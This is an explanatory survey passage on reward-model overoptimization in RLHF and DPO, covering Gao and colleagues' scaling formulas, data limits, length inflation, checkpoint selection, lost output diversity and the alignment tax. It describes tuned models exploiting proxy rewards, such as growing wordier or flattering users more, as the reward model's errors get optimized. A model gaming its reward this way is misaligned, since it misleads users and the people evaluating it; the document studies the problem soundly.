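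The ideal policy also treats every prompt separately, so its answers to a medical question depend only on the rewards for answers to that question. A real network uses the same weights for all prompts, so an update that makes it praise users' poems more may also make it agree more readily with their self-diagnoses, even where the reward model scores corrections higher. Flattery would then increase on prompts where the covariance formula predicts a decrease. The formula also predicts no change on a prompt whose answers all have the same reward, but gradient training on other prompts can change those answers considerably.

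## Experiments with a simulated human judge: the rewarded quality rises, then falls

Calculations for an ideal optimizer show which curves are possible, but not which one a real reward model and training run will produce. Finding out requires measuring the true reward at many optimization strengths, and each measurement needs many human judgments because the differences between neighbouring strengths are small. To avoid collecting so many judgments, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges.

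### The design

In "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization", Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter reward model that Ouyang and colleagues had trained on human comparisons as the "gold" model, treating its scores as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers from a GPT-3 policy, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. Then they optimized the policy against a proxy, using PPO or best-of-n, and scored the resulting answers with the gold model. Because gold scores need no human labelling, they could measure the true reward at many optimization strengths. They set the untuned policy's average gold score to zero and scaled the scores to a standard deviation of 1.

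As optimization got stronger, the proxy reward kept climbing, but the gold reward rose and then fell, as it did in the runs of Khalaf and colleagues.

### Two formulas and their peaks

Gao and colleagues looked for formulas that give the gold reward R as a function of the distance d = √KL. For best-of-n they settled on

R = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning on

R = d(α − β log d)

Here α governs how fast the gold reward climbs, and β, which is not the KL penalty weight, how strongly the curve bends down.

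The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak lies at d = α/2β, and putting that back into the formula gives a height of α²/4β. (A figure caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but that is where the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β. This is zero when log d = α/β − 1, so the peak lies at

d = e^(α/β − 1)

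and its height is β times that distance.

Suppose best-of-n has α = 1 and β = 0.25. The gold reward then peaks at d = 2, one standard deviation above its starting level. This is a KL of 4 nats, or an n of about 150. The reward falls back to its starting level at d = 4, but that is 16 nats and would take an n of about 24 million. In general, the gain returns to zero at four times the KL of the peak under the best-of-n formula, and at about 7.4 times under the reinforcement learning formula. Best-of-n users are therefore unlikely to lose the whole gain, though they can easily waste computing by sampling more answers than they need to reach the peak.

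The formulas summarize data and do not come from a theory. The one for reinforcement learning must be wrong for very mild tuning, because its slope is infinite at d = 0. The team tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which makes the slope finite, but that version extrapolated worse.

They did suggest what α and β might stand for. If quality and the reward model's error both follow bell curves and are independent, a fixed share of every gain in proxy reward is real:

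share = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

When the two variances are equal, half the apparent gain is real. Errors of this kind cannot make the gold reward fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute the fall, and therefore most of β, to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. They did not test this explanation directly, but it fits their finding that β shrinks smoothly as the reward model gets larger.

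### How well the formulas predict

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats of KL. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the formula accurately predicted the new part of the curve. The reinforcement learning formula also extrapolated from low to high KL, but they had already seen the whole curves when they chose it. They never found a satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, although its curve looks simpler because it only rises.

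The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and the scores for a single prompt can follow a different pattern. For one prompt in the paper, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy score at n = 10 was "A sponge" (proxy score 0.23, gold score 0.48). At n = 100 it was a sentence about a tornado (proxy score 0.90, gold score −0.34). At n = 30,000 it was a definition of a pothole, and the gold score was back up to 0.55.

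### Penalties and fresh comparisons

The KL penalty acted much like early stopping, but it also widened the gap between the two rewards. At a given KL, runs with a penalty reached a higher proxy reward than runs without one, but not a higher gold reward. PPO's built-in limit on the size of each update seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, and the team could not explain why.

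Collecting fresh comparisons along the way is a more promising remedy. Suppose a developer splits the distance d into k equal stages and trains a new reward model on new comparisons before each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, Gao and colleagues calculate that the final gold reward rises by

β · d · log k

As a result, the peak moves k times as far out and becomes k times as high. This cannot continue indefinitely, because adding stages makes each one shorter, and the formula fails at short distances. Gao and colleagues did not test the predicted scaling experimentally.

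### How many comparisons a reward model needs

More comparisons gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimization, but only above a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693 (log 2). Training on 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686, and going through the same 2,000 four times gave 0.684, while 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. The reward models therefore needed more distinct examples rather than more training steps. Because the loss is continuous, all-or-nothing scoring cannot have produced the threshold. Larger reward models needed nearly as many comparisons to pass it, which contradicted some of OpenAI's other internal results, and the team said this might be specific to their set-up.

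Above the threshold, Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for how α and β change with the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues studied this question in 2026 with much larger models. Their gold reward model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. They trained proxies on ten datasets of 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and for each proxy they found the n, up to 8,192, at which the gold reward peaked. They repeated this with exponential tilting, the ideal version of reinforcement learning.

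Their theory sets two limits on the gain in true reward, and the lower one applies. The first comes from KL. If rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, a policy that moves K nats cannot gain more than σ√(2K), however much it knows. The second comes from data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and if a share p of those suit a given prompt, the policy has information on about 2pM candidates. The best of k candidates exceeds the average by at most about σ√(2 log k). Together,

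gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Apart from constants, this is the √min{log M, K} rule.

Extra KL is useful only while K is below log(2pM), so each additional useful nat requires M to grow by a factor of e, or about 2.7. A team that collects ten times as many comparisons can use only 2.3 more nats. Returns also diminish because the gain depends on the square root of the useful KL. Going from 4 useful nats to 9 raises the limit by half and takes about 148 times as many comparisons.

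That is the minimum the theory allows. The procedure the paper proves will work compares every pair in a small set of answers, so M comparisons cover only about √(2M) answers, and each extra nat takes about 7.4 times as many comparisons. The factor for an efficient method lies between that minimum and 7.4.

A curve of the form a + b√(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation (R²) in peak gold reward, which is good evidence against faster growth. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √M explained only 80% and a straight line in M only 57%. The square root is much less certain than the logarithm for that proxy, because a curve in log M explained 99.0%, against 99.2% for √(log M). For the two larger proxies, the square root predicted significantly better. The experiments tested only the data half of the law and involved no policy training, so they did not measure the factor of 2.7, which the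 theory predicts. The law also does not describe the fall after the peak, because it concerns the largest gain that the data allow.

### Label noise

Gao and colleagues gave their proxies perfectly consistent labels. Human labels are much noisier, so Aouad and colleagues repeated their runs with the two smaller proxies, sampling each label from the Bradley-Terry model. Of these labels, 33.6% differed from the noiseless ones.

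The peak reward still grew roughly as √(log M), but the fit was looser, with an R² of 0.95 to 0.96. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted slightly better. The theory gives the same growth rate with noisy labels but a smaller guaranteed gain, and the paper suggests that the pattern emerges only with more comparisons, once the noise has averaged out. These results suggest that label noise increases the number of comparisons needed for a given gain but does not change how the gain grows with data. However, the fits cover only the height of the peak, and a developer with noisy labels also needs to know how early the peak comes.

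### DPO overoptimizes without a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that DPO overoptimizes even though it has no separate reward model. They trained open Pythia models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, each at seven penalty weights. GPT-4 was the gold judge and compared each model's summaries with the reference summaries in the dataset.

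The win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. Runs with a weak penalty did best after a quarter of the first pass through the training data, then declined as KL kept rising. The reinforcement learning formula of Gao and colleagues fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in √KL, the shape of the best-of-n formula, did about as well. The experiment therefore confirms that the win rate peaks, but not that DPO follows the reinforcement learning curve. IPO reached lower KL at the same penalty weights and overoptimized less.

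Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) propose a mechanism in *3D-Properties*. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the rejected and the preferred answer, so training can reduce it just by making the rejected answer less likely. They demonstrated this on a toy network with 4 prompts and 10 possible answers, two of which never appeared in the training data. At first the preferred answers became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. Later the preferred answers also lost probability, which shifted to the two unseen answers.

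Yan and colleagues explain this by the loss responding more strongly to changes in the smaller probability. If the preferred answer has a probability of 0.2 and the rejected one 0.002, the derivative with respect to the rejected answer's probability is 100 times as large. This explanation is incomplete, because the derivatives with respect to the log-probabilities are always equal and opposite. It also depends on the two answers being similar, so that lowering the probability of one lowers the other's too. Yan and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that preferred and rejected answers often share many tokens.

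A falling probability for preferred answers is not necessarily a bad sign, though. In experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, the win rate improved at first as that probability fell, and got worse only after the probability had fallen a long way.

### Answer length

Length is the easiest side effect to measure in these experiments, because it only requires counting tokens. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) uses two public datasets in which people slightly preferred longer answers. Preferred replies in dialogues averaged 80 tokens and rejected ones 76, and for summaries the averages were 38 and 35. After DPO, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model wrote answers about twice as long on average as either kind. The team tested penalty weights of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, where a smaller weight allows stronger optimization, and answers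 got longer with each reduction.

In one run on the dialogue data, Park and colleagues trained for two epochs at a penalty weight of 0.1 and tested checkpoints along the way. Within the first 10% of the first epoch, answers were already almost twice as long as before DPO, and the win rate, again judged by GPT-4, was at its highest. After that, length and KL kept rising while the win rate did not improve.

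They then subtracted a small penalty for each token from the reward that DPO implicitly learns. With this penalty, answers hardly grew, and the win rate improved steadily through both epochs. The final model had a higher win rate than the standard one, with less than 40% of its KL and answers almost half as long.

GPT-4 favours long answers. Park and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a model's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, had a correlation of 0.96 with the number of different tokens in its answers. They suspect that standard DPO peaks early because the model quickly becomes wordier, which raises its win rate, and then fails to learn subtler features of good answers. If so, part of the early peak reflects GPT-4's preference for length, and quality improved less before the peak than the win rate suggests.

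Rafailov and colleagues later tested the same length penalty on the summarization task across a range of KL budgets. The win rate still rose and then fell as the budget increased, and at low KL the penalized model did worse than the standard one. Length is therefore one of several causes of overoptimization.

Checks on existing data can miss the problem. When Park and colleagues scored the answers in the dataset with the reward implicit in the DPO model, length explained little or none of the variation in scores. For answers the DPO model had written itself, length explained 30% to 46%.

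### Why the evaluation loss picks the wrong checkpoint

Stopping when the loss on held-out data is lowest is a common way to avoid overtraining, but it works badly for DPO. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) trained four open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters and tested them after every epoch. The DPO models' win rates against their own starting points rose for the first few epochs and then dropped sharply. The checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss was not the best one, and higher losses went with better win rates. Rafailov and colleagues had likewise found little or no relation between a DPO model's loss and its win rate. The loss measures how well the model ranks existing answers, which other models had written in Barla and colleagues' data, while the win rate depends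 on what the tuned model writes.

Comparing losses between runs can be even more misleading. The DPO loss on a pair of answers is log(1 + e^(−βΔ)), where β is the penalty weight and Δ measures how far training has widened the gap between the answers' log-probabilities. Only the product βΔ matters, so a run with β = 0.01 and Δ = 100 has the same loss as one with β = 0.02 and Δ = 50, although the first has widened the gap twice as much. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, trained two such models with nearly identical validation losses, but their KL differed by a factor of about 3 and their win rates by about 14 percentage points.

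Kruzhilov also showed that DPO's penalty weight is an unreliable measure of optimization strength. A smaller weight should let the model drift further, but it also shrinks the gradient, the signal that drives each update. At the start of training, the gradient is exactly proportional to the weight. In a sweep with plain gradient descent and a fixed learning rate, a model trained at a weight of 0.0005 barely moved from its starting point. KL peaked at 0.83 nats per token at a weight of 0.002 and fell to 0.54 at a weight of 0.01. A side effect that grows with KL would therefore rise and fall when plotted against the weight, and could be mistaken for one that reverses as optimization gets stronger. Adaptive optimizers such as AdamW, which most developers use, hide much of this effect except at very small weights. Measuring the KL that each run reached avoids the problem.

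Barla and colleagues proposed a way to prevent the decline. They split the training comparisons into two to four parts and train a small add-on to the model on each. When the combined model writes an answer, it gives each token the lowest probability that any add-on assigns, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. An answer that only one add-on has learned to favour, perhaps because of a quirk in its share of the data, then gets little extra weight. With enough parts, the win rate rose and stayed up. Too many parts made results worse, because each add-on then had too little data. At their best epochs, a Llama model won 76% of comparisons with its starting point and a Mistral model 87%, compared with 71% and 83% for the better of two rival methods. The mathematical guarantee covers only a simplified setting with a finite list of prompts and answers. All the training runs used a single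 random seed, so the steady win rates need replication.

### What a simulated judge cannot show

The gold judge is itself a model that makes errors. In the riddle from Gao and colleagues, it scored the definition of a pothole at 0.55 and the correct answer, "A sponge", at 0.48. If the proxy shares such an error, optimizing against it raises the gold reward, and the error looks like an improvement. Gao and colleagues list the correlation between reward models among their reasons for caution. Their gold model and proxies were all based on GPT-3, so real quality may well peak earlier, or fall further, than in the simulation. The simulation also leaves out any gap between the answers people mark as better and the answers they would want.

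Even a perfect gold judge would measure only the quality that the reward is meant to capture, not other properties such as output diversity or calibration. The covariance formula also gives no reason to expect side effects to appear only after the gold reward peaks. In the dialogue run of Park and colleagues, answers had already almost doubled in length when the win rate peaked, so stopping training at that point would still have produced a much wordier model.

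## Varying the KL penalty: output diversity

Gold scores and win rates measure the quality of each answer separately, so a model that always gives the same good answer can get a perfect score. But variety matters when a user wants several story ideas, when a program samples many attempts at a hard problem, or when people disagree about which answer is best. To see how variety changes with optimization strength, researchers train the same model several times with different KL penalty weights and compare how much its answers vary.

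### Measuring diversity

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, distinguish per-input from across-input diversity. To measure per-input diversity, they sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts, scored how much each set of 16 varied, and averaged the scores. To measure across-input diversity, they took one answer to each of the 500 prompts and scored those as a single set. A model can lose per-input diversity but keep across-input diversity if it always summarizes a given post the same way but writes different summaries for different posts. Mode collapse is when a policy puts most of its probability on a few kinds of answer.

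The usual metrics capture different things:

- Distinct n-grams are the share of short token sequences in a set of answers that are not repeats. Longer texts repeat more, so Kirk and colleagues used a version that corrects for length. Self-BLEU measures the reverse, the overlap in wording between each answer and the rest.
- Embedding distance measures variety of content. A separate model turns each answer into a vector, and the score is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the vectors.
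- Entropy is the average of −log π(y|x) over the policy's own answers. A policy that chooses evenly among 100 answers has an entropy of log 100, or 4.6 nats.

None of these metrics distinguishes useful variety from nonsense. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked a DPO model for two-sentence stories about a doctor, and it kept naming her Dr. Amelia. Raising the sampling temperature to 1.4, which makes unlikely tokens more likely, produced new names but also non-words and fragments of code. Diversity scores therefore need to be reported together with a measure of quality.

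### Why the objective concentrates probability

The KL divergence from the reference policy has two parts, so the RLHF objective can be written as

average reward + β · entropy of π + β · average of log π_ref

Maximizing the reward term alone would put all the probability on the highest-scoring answer. The entropy term favours spreading it out, and the last term favours answers that are likely under the reference policy. The penalty weight β scales both of these terms relative to the reward.

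Suppose the reference policy chooses evenly among 100 good answers, and the reward model scores one of them 0.46 higher than the rest. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, people would prefer that answer to any one of the others only 61% of the time. With a KL penalty weight of 0.1, the ideal policy multiplies that answer's odds by exp(0.46/0.1), or about 100, and chooses it half the time. With a weight of 0.05, the policy chooses it 99% of the time.

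Slocum and colleagues make the same point about disagreement between people. If 80% of raters prefer one of two answers that were equally likely before tuning, the ideal policy at a KL weight of 0.1 gives that answer 99.9999% of the time. They give 0.01 to 0.1 as the typical range of weights, though the effect of a weight also depends on the scale of the rewards.

Slocum and colleagues attribute the collapse in diversity to the KL term, whereas *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximizing average reward and treats the KL penalty as only opposing that maximization. The formula supports the second account, since removing the penalty would make the collapse complete. Slocum and colleagues do identify a real limitation, however, which is that a single weight controls both variety and closeness to the reference policy, so a developer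 cannot increase one without increasing the other.

However, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) points out that the ideal policy keeps answers with exactly equal rewards in the same proportions as the reference policy, whatever the weight of the KL penalty. If the reference policy solves a problem by one method 90% of the time and by an equally rewarded method 10% of the time, the ideal policy will too. Exact ties are common when a program marks answers right or wrong, but rare when a reward model gives finely graded scores.

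### What a KL budget allows

If a policy starts with 100 equally likely good answers and narrows to 10 of them, still equally likely, its KL divergence from the starting policy is log(100/10), or 2.3 nats. Narrowing to one answer takes log 100, or 4.6 nats. A KL budget therefore limits the loss of variety but doesn't prevent it. In this example, a budget of 2.3 nats rules out narrowing to one answer, but it would let the policy give one answer 64% of the probability and split the rest evenly among the other 99.

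Collapsing to one answer requires less KL divergence from the reference policy when that policy already favours the answer. The divergence equals minus the log of the answer's original probability, so it is 2.3 nats for an answer that the reference policy gives one time in ten, however many alternatives there are. The roughly 10 nats that OpenAI reported for typical reinforcement learning runs would be enough to narrow 22,000 equally likely answers to one. KL divergence does not measure whether the lost answers were good or bad.

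### Two sweeps that point in opposite directions

Kirk and colleagues trained LLaMA, an open 7-billion-parameter model, to summarize Reddit posts. They compared the SFT model, best-of-16 sampling and an RLHF model trained with PPO at a KL penalty weight of 0.05. RLHF produced better summaries than SFT, but its summaries of the same post were much less diverse, both in wording and in embedding distance. Diversity across different posts fell much less.

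They repeated the comparison with five sizes of another open model, OPT. At the largest size, 6.7 billion parameters, the scores were:

| Metric | SFT, per input | RLHF, per input | SFT, across inputs | RLHF, across inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Embedding distance | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The RLHF model wrote nearly the same summary each time it summarized a given post, but its summaries of different posts varied as much as the SFT model's.

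Best-of-16 matched or exceeded the SFT model's across-input diversity on both metrics in the LLaMA experiment, so using a reward model does not by itself make answers to different prompts more alike. Kirk and colleagues do not report best-of-16's per-input diversity, but its KL divergence from the SFT model is at most 1.84 nats. If the SFT model had 100 equally likely answers to a prompt, best-of-16 would therefore keep at least as much entropy as an even choice among about 16.

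When LLaMA was trained with KL penalty weights of 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0, larger weights gave lower per-input diversity and generally worse summaries. This was unexpected, because a larger weight should hold the policy closer to the SFT model, whose outputs are diverse.

Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found the opposite when they trained the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma-2B with KL penalty weights of 0.05 and 0.075. The larger weight gave more diversity and a lower reward, as the theory predicts.

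The two sweeps share only one KL weight, 0.05, and Kirk and colleagues tested no weight between 0.05 and 0.5. Diversity could therefore rise as the weight increases slightly from 0.05, then fall by the time it reaches 0.5. But if training solved the objective, diversity could not keep falling as the weight grew, because an infinite weight would leave the SFT model unchanged, and that model was the most diverse of all. Either diversity rises again at some weight above 1.0, or the runs with large weights ended far from the optimal policy.

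The second possibility seems likelier. Kirk and colleagues' PPO settings rescale the training signal to a standard size in each batch, so raising the KL weight makes the KL estimate outweigh the reward without making the updates smaller. That estimate is noisy because it comes from individual sampled answers, and training that follows noise could lower quality and diversity together. This is a conjecture, and testing it would require the KL that each run reached, which Kirk and colleagues do not report for the sweep. Differences in code may matter too. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) notes that training libraries estimate the KL and add it to the objective in many different ways, and that nobody had compared them systematically.

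A penalty sweep keeps the model, data and reward model fixed, so a difference between runs comes from the penalty weight or from chance. But these sweeps test only two or four settings, which is too few to distinguish a threshold from a gradual slope. All the models have 7 billion parameters or fewer, and the comparisons use only the final model of each run.

Sun and colleagues also tracked the share of distinct n-grams, a measure of output diversity, during ordinary RLHF of Gemma-2B on summaries. It dropped early from the SFT level and stayed low until training ended at step 4,640, although the reward was still improving late in the run. Stopping somewhat earlier, which has effects similar to a KL penalty's, would have preserved little diversity in this run. Answer length in the DPO experiments also changed most at the start.

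The size of the loss also depends on the task. For summaries, RLHF cut Gemma-2B's share of distinct n-grams from 0.40 to 0.21. On general instructions, the share fell only from 0.19 to 0.17, and for the larger Gemma-7B it rose from 0.21 to 0.23. By other measures, however, Gemma-7B's answers became more alike in both wording and content. The length-corrected n-gram score fell slightly, self-BLEU rose from 0.23 to 0.27, and the average similarity between answers rose from 0.64 to 0.73. Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful difference in diversity between their instruction-following models, and suspected that metrics designed for single sentences work badly on long answers.

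### Other divergences

The standard penalty is the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the tuned policy's answers, so dropping one of 100 equally likely answers raises it by only 0.01 nats. The forward KL divergence averages over the reference policy's answers instead, so it becomes infinite if the tuned policy completely drops any of them. Many researchers therefore expected forward KL to preserve diversity.

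Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, adapted DPO to several divergences and trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on a public set of dialogue comparisons. With reverse KL, the model's accuracy on preferences was 67.2% and the entropy of its answers was 12.25. With forward KL, entropy rose to 13.01 but accuracy fell to 54.3% (guessing would give 50%). The Jensen-Shannon divergence, a compromise between the two, kept accuracy at 66.8% but raised entropy only to 12.31. The forward KL model had barely learned the preferences, so much of its extra variety may reflect weaker optimization.

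GX-Chen and colleagues argue that variety depends mainly on the strength of the penalty and the scale of the rewards, not on the direction of the KL. A calculation shows why. Under a forward KL penalty, the ideal policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by β/(c − r), where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose again that there are 100 equally likely answers, and that one has a reward 1 point above the others. The ideal policies give that answer these shares:

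| Penalty weight | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 90% |
| 0.01 | over 99.99% | 99% |

Forward KL changes the policy less than reverse KL at small weights and more at large ones, and under both penalties the policy collapses as the weight shrinks. In this simple case, any policy that one penalty produces can also be produced by the other at a different weight. Comparing the two divergences at the same nominal weight therefore partly compares different optimization strengths.

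### Paying for variety directly

Slocum and colleagues instead gave the entropy term its own weight, α, and kept β for the reference term. The ideal policy is then the ordinary DPO policy with each complete answer's probability raised to the power β/α and rescaled. This works like a temperature of α/β applied to complete answers. Unlike ordinary token-by-token temperature, it preserves the answers' order of likelihood.

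One study trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral chat model on dialogue preferences at whole-answer temperatures from 1 (standard DPO) to 11, and scored 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. Embedding distance and logical disagreement between answers rose steadily with temperature. A GPT model's ratings of content variety rose at first but fell at the highest temperatures. Quality also declined eventually, but the answers never became mostly nonsense.

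The extra variety helped on the hardest questions in a set of school mathematics problems, where the method needed 84 attempts to match what DPO achieved with 128. On easy and medium questions, standard DPO did best, because concentrating on the most likely answer works well when that answer is usually right.

In *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026) looked for the highest-entropy policy whose average reward is at least as high as the RLHF policy's. This policy gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(λ · r), with no reference-policy term. In theory, it cannot be less diverse than the RLHF policy, because the RLHF policy itself meets the reward condition. The practical training method sets λ by hand, however, so this guarantee may not hold for it.

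Their sweep of the entropy weight, 1/λ, on the 1.5-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 is one of the few with five settings. A smaller weight means stronger optimization. Diversity is an average of scores for wording, meaning and syntax, and quality is a GPT-4o grade on the conversation benchmark MT-Bench:

| Entropy weight | Diversity | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 43.6 | 6.31 |
| 0.006 | 43.2 | 6.34 |
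| 0.004 | 42.9 | 6.54 |
| 0.002 | 41.7 | 6.48 |
| 0.001 | 41.8 | 6.30 |

As optimization got stronger, diversity fell gradually and then levelled off, while quality rose and then fell. The usual RLHF objective gave a diversity of 40.4 and a quality of 6.30, and every setting had higher diversity and at least equal quality. The paper's main comparison uses the weight of 0.004, which gave the highest quality in this table. These models had already been instruction-tuned, which may be why RLHF lowered their diversity by only about a point, far less than in Kirk and colleagues' experiments.

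Pan and colleagues also tested the method of Slocum and colleagues. It raised diversity on three of four models, but on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model it lowered diversity from 39.5 to 37.2 and quality from 7.67 to 6.71. When Pan and colleagues used their own method in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, entropy rose so far that the reward dropped sharply, because a model that fails at a problem can still lower its loss by becoming more random. They solved this by rewarding entropy only for correct answers.

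Other remedies change the reward. Sun and colleagues add a "curiosity" bonus for text whose continuation a small side network predicts badly. On summaries, this raised Gemma-2B's share of distinct n-grams from 0.21 to 0.28 with a slightly higher reward, though the share was still below the SFT model's 0.40. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward of good answers that the reference policy rarely gives. In the example of the two methods used 90% and 10% of the time, a bonus of 0.22 points for the rarer one would make them equally likely at a penalty weight of 0.1.

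These results suggest that the standard objective reduces variety more than its gains in quality require. But quality still fell in both entropy sweeps once the objective favored variety strongly enough.

### Released models, and variety that a prompt recovers

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 leading models on requests that have many good answers, such as rolling an imaginary 20-sided die, and found that the models' answers varied significantly less than those of human writers. The benchmark groups equivalent answers together and counts the groups, so rewording an answer earns no credit (*Creative Preference Optimization*, 2025).

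*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that models repeat themselves when answering open-ended questions, and that different models give similar answers. But Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that part of this evidence does not hold up. Four kinds of analysis contradicted the original paper's leading example, that answers to "Write a metaphor involving time" fall into just two clusters. The original paper had also measured similarity against answers to unrelated prompts, which is a weak comparison because any two answers to the same question share a subject. Some excess similarity remained, and the re-evaluation leaves open whether the effect is real.

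Measurements of released models cannot isolate the effect of preference tuning on output diversity. Developers rarely disclose how strongly they optimized a model, and models trained on similar text may resemble one another before any tuning.

Two studies help show whether tuning destroys variety or only hides it. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably raises measured diversity, contrary to the original paper's conclusion that the remedy has to come from training. Zhang and colleagues also got more varied answers by letting a model see its earlier answers as it generated new ones. At least some of the alternatives must therefore still be available to the model, even when it almost never gives them by default. This fits the theory, in which the ideal policy makes answers rarer but never removes them, and the distribution of answers changes with the prompt.

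However, asking a tuned model for variety may recover only some of what tuning removed. A model asked for ten different metaphors may produce ten that its untuned version would seldom have written, and miss others that it would have written. Repeating a penalty sweep with and without such a prompt would show whether prompting recovers a smaller share of the lost variety as optimization gets stronger.

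## Testing successive checkpoints: unrelated abilities

Preference tuning can also weaken skills unrelated to the preference data, such as translating French or finding a fact in a passage. Researchers call this forgetting, and they call the resulting drop in test scores the alignment tax. To track the loss, they save checkpoints during a training run and give each one the same tests.

### Why forgetting happens

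The KL penalty limits drift only on the training prompts, but the model uses the same weights for every prompt. An update that raises the reward therefore also changes how the model translates, and nothing in the objective limits that change.

If Δ is the total change in the weights, the loss on an unrelated task changes by roughly

G · Δ + ½ Δᵀ H Δ

where G is the slope of that task's loss at the starting point and H is its curvature. The slope term can help or harm, depending on whether the direction that raises the reward happens to suit the other task. The curvature term usually harms, because pretraining has already brought the weights near a low point of the loss, and most directions from there lead uphill. Doubling the distance doubles the slope term and quadruples the curvature term. An unrelated skill may therefore improve for a while and then decline.

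### InstructGPT and the pretraining mix

Ouyang and colleagues ran into the problem in 2022, when they gave their tuned GPT-3 models a set of public benchmarks. These are the scores of the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, when the prompt included a few solved examples:

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (reading) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
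| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The model after RLHF scored 18 points below GPT-3 on SQuAD and 13 points below it on translation. How much of such a loss RLHF causes depends on the prompt. On DROP, the SFT model did as well as GPT-3 when the prompt included solved examples. Without them, the SFT model scored 15.8 against GPT-3's 27.5, and the RLHF model scored only slightly lower, at 13.1. The columns also separate the effects of the stages only roughly, because the RLHF runs started from a different SFT model, trained for fewer epochs on a mixture that included some pretraining text.

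The measured drop in ability also depends on the baseline. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the alignment tax as the pretrained model's score minus the score after safety training, which includes any drop during supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Other studies use the SFT model as the baseline, so they include only the drop from preference tuning.

Ouyang and colleagues fixed most of the damage by adding a term to the objective:

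γ · average, over pretraining text x, of log π(x)

This term raises the reward when the policy still predicts ordinary internet text well. A weight γ of 27.8 worked for every model size, and the contractors liked the answers about as much as before. The extra text doubled the training time.

Strengthening the KL penalty did not work as a substitute. When the team raised the penalty weight to 100 times its default on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the reward fell sharply, and scores on SQuAD and DROP still did not fully recover. One would expect this from a penalty that applies only to the training prompts.

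The pretraining text did not protect the model's scores indefinitely. When the team trained the same small model for twice the usual length, with three random seeds and the pretraining text included, its scores on SQuAD and DROP began above GPT-3's and ended slightly below.

### Forgetting as the reward rises

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, tracked the loss of unrelated abilities through a training run. They fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B on shared chatbot conversations, then tuned it for helpfulness and harmlessness with a repeated form of best-of-n. In each round, the current model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, the reward model picked the best answer to each prompt, and the team fine-tuned the model on those answers.

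Repeated rounds of selection optimize much more strongly than a single round. If every round reproduced best-of-32 perfectly, ten rounds would be equivalent to best-of-n with n = 32¹⁰ (about 10¹⁵), with a KL divergence of about 34 nats. Fine-tuning on 2,048 examples surely falls well short of that.

The team tested three groups of skills: common-sense questions (ARC, RACE and PIQA), reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP) and French-to-English translation. As the reward rose within a single run, reading comprehension and translation kept getting worse, while common-sense performance improved at first and then declined.

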